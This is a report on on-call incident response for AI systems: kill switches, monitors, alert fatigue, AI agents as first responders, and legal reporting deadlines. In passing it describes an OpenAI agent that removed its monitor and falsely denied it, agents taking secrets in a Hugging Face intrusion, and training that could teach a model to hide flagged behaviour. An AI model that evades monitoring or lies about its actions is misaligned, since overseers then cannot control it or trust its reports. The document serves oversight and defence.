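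Stopping the model also may not stop programs it has already started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying research process may continue after Control Room cuts off the model. A script that copies files could keep running, and a stolen credential would still work until someone revoked it.

As a compromise, OpenAI is developing software that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. Staff who are awake could prevent an unnecessary stop, and an agent would no longer continue all night because nobody answered a page. But if nobody is on duty, every false critical alert would stop a job. According to CIOL, OpenAI has not published how often Control Room has stopped jobs or how many of those stops followed false alerts, so outsiders can't tell whether its thresholds are reasonable.

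In training, automatic stops can also teach a model to hide its behaviour. If software ended every flagged attempt before it earned a reward, the model would earn rewards only for attempts the monitor did not flag. When a monitor flags a training example, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the example in training. It runs the monitor separately so that monitoring does not delay the attempt. Pausing the whole job for an investigation avoids favouring unflagged attempts, but it also stops every harmless attempt.

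Stopping agents early also leaves researchers with less evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that safeguards that block actions limit what the company can learn about how models would behave without them. This is a reason to let an agent continue in a well-isolated test with no valuable data or credentials, but a weak one once the agent has reached the internet.

The customer version of the system monitors tool use by models above OpenAI's critical cybersecurity threshold and can pause a conversation, but it does not routinely send cases to OpenAI's staff. Business customers can receive the alerts through a webhook, an automatic message to their own software. The monitoring covers tool requests made through OpenAI's Responses API but not through its older Chat Completions API. The monitor may have less context when OpenAI has agreed not to retain a customer's data.

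## Who answers the alert in 2026

OpenAI's software can stop a research job within 35 seconds, but a person still has to find out what happened and decide when work can resume. An engineer can often end an outage before anyone understands it. A drop in answer quality may take days to confirm, and an agent exceeding its permissions may do more damage while the responder reads its log.

### The first half hour

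In a conventional outage, the on-call engineer checks which regions, server pools and software versions are failing, then looks for a change that began at about the same time. If there is one, the engineer reverses it without waiting for an explanation. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a case in the system that tests the company's code before release. At 10 p.m. an engineer learned that about 44 tests weren't running. The cause was a feature flag (a switch that activates part of a program without a new release) that had come on that morning. The engineer asked a colleague to turn it off, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal.

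A quality alert should wake someone only in a few cases, such as a sharp drop after a release. The on-call engineer should therefore start by checking recent changes to the model, prompt, default settings and routing for the affected users. The engineer should also read a few answers the judge model failed, in case the judge changed rather than the product. If a recent change could explain the alert, the engineer rolls back that release or prompt. Otherwise, moving the affected traffic to other servers or an older model may help until the morning.

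Confirming that a rollback worked takes much longer than doing it. If failures had risen from 3% to 6%, the sample-size formula used earlier for quality declines gives about 745 graded answers from before the rollback and as many from after it. At 500 graded answers a day, collecting the second set takes about a day and a half. The on-call engineer will therefore usually hand over an open incident in the morning, even if the rollback worked at once.

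When an agent has acted outside its permissions, the responder reads its trajectory and checks it against network and identity logs that the agent couldn't edit. Asking the agent is not enough, since one of OpenAI's agents falsely denied in October that it had removed a monitor. If the agent is still running, the responder should pause it and revoke its credentials before investigating further, though OpenAI's staff let the run continue on June 27. If the problem comes from one tool, such as a browser that has loaded a page with malicious instructions, disabling that tool for every agent may be enough.

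| | Conventional outage | Fall in answer quality | Agent outside its permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Error rates by region, server pool and version, with recent changes | Graded answers by user group, recent changes, and a few answers that a person has read | Trajectory, independent logs, and what the agent's credentials allow |
| First containment step | Roll back the release or move traffic | Roll back the release or prompt, or switch model | Pause the agent and revoke its credentials, or disable one tool |
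| People | On-call engineer, plus an incident manager if it is large | Engineer who can change the prompt and model, then an evaluation specialist | Security responder, the agent's owner and someone who may stop the workload |
| Test for closing | Error rate stays normal for an hour | A new graded sample from the same users is normal | Responders have accounted for every action, the old credentials fail, and other runs are clean |

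The closing test for the agent also requires a named person to approve the restart. That person must know how the agent got out and which change now prevents it from getting out again.

### Who carries the pager

Infrastructure engineers know the servers, model-quality engineers know the prompts and evaluations, and security or safety staff know how to contain an intrusion and preserve evidence. A large company can give each group its own rotation. Under Google's rule of eight people for a single-site rotation, three rotations would take 24 people, more than many companies can spare.

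Most quality alerts are tickets, so the quality group can usually work only in the daytime. A small company can have a single on-call rotation at night. Its members need authority to roll back releases, disable tools and pause agents without asking anyone, and a list of specialists to call afterwards. They don't need to be able to explain a model's behaviour.

A general rotation works only if the page identifies the failing part. tianpan.co's *Your On-Call Rotation Needs an AI-Literacy Prerequisite Before It Pages Anyone* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, describes audits at three organizations that paged people based on a single health score for an AI feature. On-call engineers couldn't tell from the score which layer had failed, so they passed every page to the AI team. The post recommends linking each alert to a dashboard that shows within 30 seconds whether any of the agent's tools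 is failing, and having new members share shifts with experienced ones. These recommendations draw on one person's experience, but they take little effort to adopt.

An alert can also reach one team when the problem belongs to another. *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie's March 2026 talk about reliability work at Anthropic, describes a rise in server errors on New Year's Eve. Palcuie asked Claude to investigate, and it found that requests with exactly 22 images were triggering a bug. About 200 accounts had all begun sending such requests that night. They belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 accounts with similar email addresses, most of which had never sent a request. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Without that finding, Palcuie would have filed a bug for the API team and not paged the account-abuse team on a holiday.

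### When the model is rented

Most companies that use AI rent the model from a provider. They can't inspect it, and often they can't roll it back. Another post on tianpan.co describes an engineer whose first instinct is to roll back the latest release, although the team hasn't released anything new. The provider may have upgraded the model without changing its name, or an outside tool may have started returning data in a different format.

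Some providers let customers request a dated version of a model, which prevents surprise upgrades until the provider retires that version. Quality can still change within a version, as it did in 2025 when routing and compiler bugs at Anthropic made answers worse. A customer therefore needs to run its own fixed test questions every day, and can add the hourly probability checks described earlier.

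The customer can also keep a second provider's model ready, but whether to switch depends on the failure. Suppose the second model fails on 8% of the product's questions because nobody has tuned the prompts for it. Switching is worthwhile if the main model is down and every request fails, but it would give users more bad answers if the main model's failure rate has risen from 3% to 6%.

Thoughtworks' *Claude outage, June 2026* (2026) covers a day when Claude returned errors across several models and products. The consultancy recommends simple fallbacks, such as replacing an AI search with a keyword search and telling users that the advanced feature is offline. It thinks automatic switching between models is worth considering but may cause problems. Each model needs its own prompts and tests, and a fallback that nobody has tried may fail when it is needed.

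Customers have more control over an agent's actions than over its answers. They usually own the tools, access tokens and data, so they can revoke a token or disable a tool without the provider's help. That was true at PocketOS, where the agent used a token from the user's machine. For a suspected fault in the model itself, the best customers can do is send the provider request IDs, exact times and a reproducible example. Reports like that helped Anthropic find its bugs, and customers should know where to send them before an incident occurs.

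### What on-call staff may read

The fastest way to diagnose a bad answer is to read the conversation, but the engineer may not be allowed to. In 2025 Willison highlighted Anthropic's explanation that its internal controls limit how and when engineers can see users' exchanges with Claude, especially those that users have not reported as feedback. In the New Year's Eve case, Palcuie had no access to personal information about the suspicious accounts, so the account-abuse team would have had to take over that part of the investigation.

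An engineer can do much of the first half hour's work without reading anything a user wrote, by counting errors by server, client version and request length, and by replaying the company's own test questions on a suspect server. Claude found the 22-image pattern by reading the raw data of individual failing requests, but a company that logs the number of attachments separately could find such a pattern without opening any requests. When these checks aren't enough, the next step is to read conversations that users have chosen to report, which can show what a fault looks like but not how common it is.

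For the remaining cases, a company can allow emergency access with a second person's approval, a time limit and a permanent log. It should write those terms in advance, because negotiating them with a privacy lawyer during an incident will take up most of the first half hour. It can also have a model read the conversations and return only a category, such as "wrong language", although a new kind of fault may not fit any category.

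Privacy also makes safety alerts about customers' agents harder to investigate than alerts about a company's own. OpenAI's monitors can compare the activity of an employee's agent with internal network logs. If a customer has paid for zero data retention, the provider may have no record of the agent's actions left to examine, and the customer's own logs become the main evidence.

### Repeated alerts and human response

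Engineers have long assumed that too many alerts make people ignore them, but the best measurements of this come from hospitals and clinics. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The clinicians' software showed them about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

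Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats, meaning the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. About 26% of a typical clinician's reminders were repeats. If the relation were causal, cutting that share to 6% would raise acceptance by a factor of 1 / 0.9⁴, or about 1.5, so a clinician who accepted 19% of reminders would accept about 29%.

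The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Reminders also generally did not lose their effect with age. Of six new reminders that the researchers could follow over time, only the one for flu vaccination peaked early and then fell, probably because patients were getting vaccinated elsewhere. But Ancker and colleagues cite a conflicting trial, in which responses to a recruitment alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

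The size of these effects probably doesn't transfer to on-call engineers. A reminder appears on a screen during an appointment, while a page interrupts someone who may be asleep and usually has to be acknowledged. The study was observational, so clinicians with many reminders may have differed in other ways. Clinicians were also often right to ignore a reminder, because they had information that wasn't in the software. When an engineer is right to dismiss a page, the fault is in the alert rule.

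The finding about repeated reminders is more likely to transfer, because it depends little on medicine. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode later repeats 88% of the time. An engineer who has judged an alert harmless once has good reason to assume the same the next time. In another experiment that Ancker and colleagues cite, researchers randomly varied how public health messages reached people. The odds of remembering a message's content fell by 41% for each extra message a week.

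More recent hospital research has produced similar findings. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. In some hospitals, staff had deliberately disabled alarms. These alarms are more like pages than reminders are, because they can signal that a patient is deteriorating.

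A team can't rely on complaints to discover that people are ignoring its alerts, because someone who has stopped reading them may seem content. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported no fatigue because the hospital's alerts were so poor that staff didn't rely on them.

The closest evidence for AI agents is Anthropic's August test of approval prompts, in which testers who had already answered many prompts rarely rejected a dangerous command. This suggests that attention can fade within one session, even if it doesn't fade over months. The practical remedy is to merge repeated alerts into one with a running count, which still shows when weak signals from one agent are accumulating.

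### AI agents as first responders

If people respond badly to many alerts, software could read them first. *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (Tane, 2026) argues that alert thresholds exist mainly to ration human attention, and that a team should create far more alerts if an agent can investigate them cheaply. These would include alerts for weak signals, such as a 3% increase in the slowest response times. The agent would dismiss false alarms, fix what it could, and page a person only for something new, attaching the evidence it had collected. Tane is building a company, Polylane, on this idea.

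The statistics partly support Tane. A team running 5,000 checks, each with one false alarm every 740 days, would get about seven false alarms a day, which is far too many to page someone for. If an agent correctly dismissed nine in ten, fewer than one a day would reach a person. But the agent, like every second-stage check, will also dismiss some real problems, and nobody will see those unless someone reviews a sample of its decisions.

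Tane also says that the only valid output of an investigation is a "diff", a proposed change to the code. That is a poor rule for the first half hour of an incident. In an outage, a rollback usually helps sooner than new code. If an agent is using a stolen credential, the responder has to revoke it, and a code change won't help at all.

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, replies that an agent able to repair a complex system is itself a complex system. Hochstein expects such agents to handle many incidents successfully, but worries that in one they can't handle, an agent will try a repair and make the problem worse before a person is paged. Engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and the agent's changes, perhaps while the agent keeps making more. Hochstein compares this with aviation accidents in which automation behaved in ways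 pilots didn't expect, and cites the Hugging Face intrusion as evidence that agents pursue goals in ways people wouldn't.

The disagreement is largely about rare failures. Letting an agent make repairs is worthwhile if

s × B > w × L

where s is the share of incidents it fixes, B is the saving from each fix, w is the share of incidents it makes worse, and L is the added loss when it does. Suppose the agent fixes 80% of incidents and saves $1,000 each time, while a bad repair costs $200,000. It must then make fewer than 0.4% of incidents worse. A team would need about 750 incidents without a harmful repair to be 95% confident of that.

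Tane suggests a two-week trial on one noisy alert, in which the agent has read-only access and engineers count how often they reach a conclusion it missed. This is a sensible test of diagnosis, but it doesn't test whether the agent would cause harm if it could make repairs. Even if the agent had made repairs, 40 incidents without harm would show only that it causes harm in fewer than about 7% of incidents.

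Limiting what the agent can do helps more than a longer trial. If the agent may only reverse a recent release, and the worst mistake costs $5,000, the acceptable share of harmful repairs rises to 16%. Forty incidents without harm would then be enough. In Google's approach, Papapanagiotou and colleagues require that people be able to interrupt any action an agent takes, and that automatic limits stop an agent caught in a loop. An agent must also be able to test an action before carrying it out. It can't shut down part of a service directly, because a separate control system first checks that the rest has enough capacity. These limits address Hochstein's scenario, although they could still allow a harmful sequence of individually permitted actions.

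### What Claude got wrong at Anthropic

Palcuie has used Claude in real incidents and considers it superhuman at collecting evidence. It writes database queries quickly, runs many at once and can keep reading logs after a person would tire. In one incident, a colleague who had been on the team for two or three months used Claude to find the cause of a crash before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of logs.

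Claude is much less reliable at identifying causes. Anthropic's servers cache intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new word. If the cache fails, the servers must reprocess many prompts, which takes a lot of extra computation. On Palcuie's graphs, requests roughly double just as errors appear. Every time, Claude attributed the errors to the increase in requests and recommended adding servers, when the team needed to repair the cache. Palcuie corrected this mistake six or seven times. An instruction about the cache can prevent that error, but Claude will still confuse correlation with cause in other situations.

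People make this mistake too, and Palcuie thinks a new team member would probably accept Claude's explanation. A confident wrong answer is therefore harmful in the first half hour, because the people who most need help are the least able to reject it. It is safer to ask Claude for several possible causes, with evidence for and against each. If a recent change is easy to reverse, the engineer can also reverse it and see whether the errors fall.

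Palcuie said Claude could not run the rotation, and Anthropic was still hiring reliability engineers. *Claude on call* describes a larger role for Claude in the company's code-testing system. There, Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and a person reviews and merges its most common kind of fix. Anthropic sells the product involved, and the article doesn't report how often the first analysis is right. Fourteen minutes is also slow for a serious outage. Google's comparable read-only system has about two minutes to add context to an alert.

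The same team has another agent that gradually releases changes using an engineer's permissions. Google's rule that each agent has its own identity is safer for on-call work, because an agent that follows a bad instruction then can't do everything the engineer could.

Vendors make larger claims. Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* reports that the company's assistant found a cause 3.5 times faster, but that figure comes from one incident. In *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026), a NeuBird AI executive claims that the company's agent can build and roll out a security patch in "milliseconds to seconds". That is hard to believe for most software, which takes longer to test. In DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), Nawaz Dhandala, head of the monitoring company OneUptime, says an agent could be given the pager today, but wants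 a person to approve production fixes. Darin Pope, one of the hosts, worries that an agent would add a check for a missing value without investigating why it was missing.

Approval is useful only if the approver understands the system, and people may lose that understanding if agents handle the easy incidents. Palcuie worries that junior engineers will get no practice before they face a fault the model can't fix, and that senior engineers will have less reason to prevent problems that no longer wake them at night. Papapanagiotou and colleagues think it is counterproductive to preserve manual skills that can't keep up with growing systems, and want engineers to design the agents' limits instead. Hochstein's scenario is a reason to keep some manual skills. A team could have engineers write down their own diagnosis before seeing the agent's, at least during the day.

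The responder also shouldn't depend on the system it repairs. Palcuie's job includes fixing Claude when Claude is unavailable. A company that uses the same hosted model for its product and its on-call agent would lose both in the same outage.

### When the law starts a clock

Legal deadlines can require a team to escalate an incident that it has already contained. The main AI rules apply to companies that develop the most capable models, and each rule's deadline is counted from a different moment.

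| Rule | Who must report | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Learning that the model was involved in a serious incident | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
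| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo | 72 hours |

The EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission has been able to enforce that duty since August 2026. The code's deadlines apply to the first report, which is followed by updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved.

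California's law has been in force since January 1, 2026, and covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines critical safety incidents narrowly. They include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage). They also include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is a legal judgment whether the October case, in which an agent removed a monitor and denied doing so, met that last condition. OpenAI did not give the case its highest severity level, but that rating does not determine whether the law requires a report, so an alert needs separate fields for severity and legal reportability.

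New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* contrasts the act's 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents with California's 15-day deadline. The heaviest duties in both states fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives New York's maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

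When New York's 72-hour reporting deadline starts to run matters more to an on-call team than the penalties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor's memo from December 2025, under which the 72 hours run from a determination that an incident has occurred. Under the bill the legislature passed that June, they ran from when a developer had facts supporting a reasonable belief that one had occurred. Because the memo is not the statute, a cautious company should plan for the earlier start. If a responder has such facts at 5 p.m. on Friday and leaves the ticket until 9 a.m. on Monday, only eight of the 72 hours remain.

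A deadline that runs from a company's determination also gives the company a reason to delay making one. To discourage this, the incident record should include when the alert fired, when a person first read it, when the facts were reasonably clear, and when someone made the decision. In the Hugging Face case, agents first took secrets on July 11, but OpenAI's alert did not come until July 19, and staff made the connection on July 20. If the EU code's five-day limit for a cybersecurity breach had applied, it would have run from July 20.

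The first report can be filed before the investigation is finished. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, New York's reporting form must cover the date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. An on-call responder can supply most of this within the first hour, but a lawyer has to decide whether the incident qualifies, so the safety rotation needs a legal contact who answers on weekends.

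A company that only rents a model generally has no duties under these frontier-model rules, but other laws may still apply. If its agent exposes personal data covered by the EU's data protection law, the company usually has 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach to notify the regulator.
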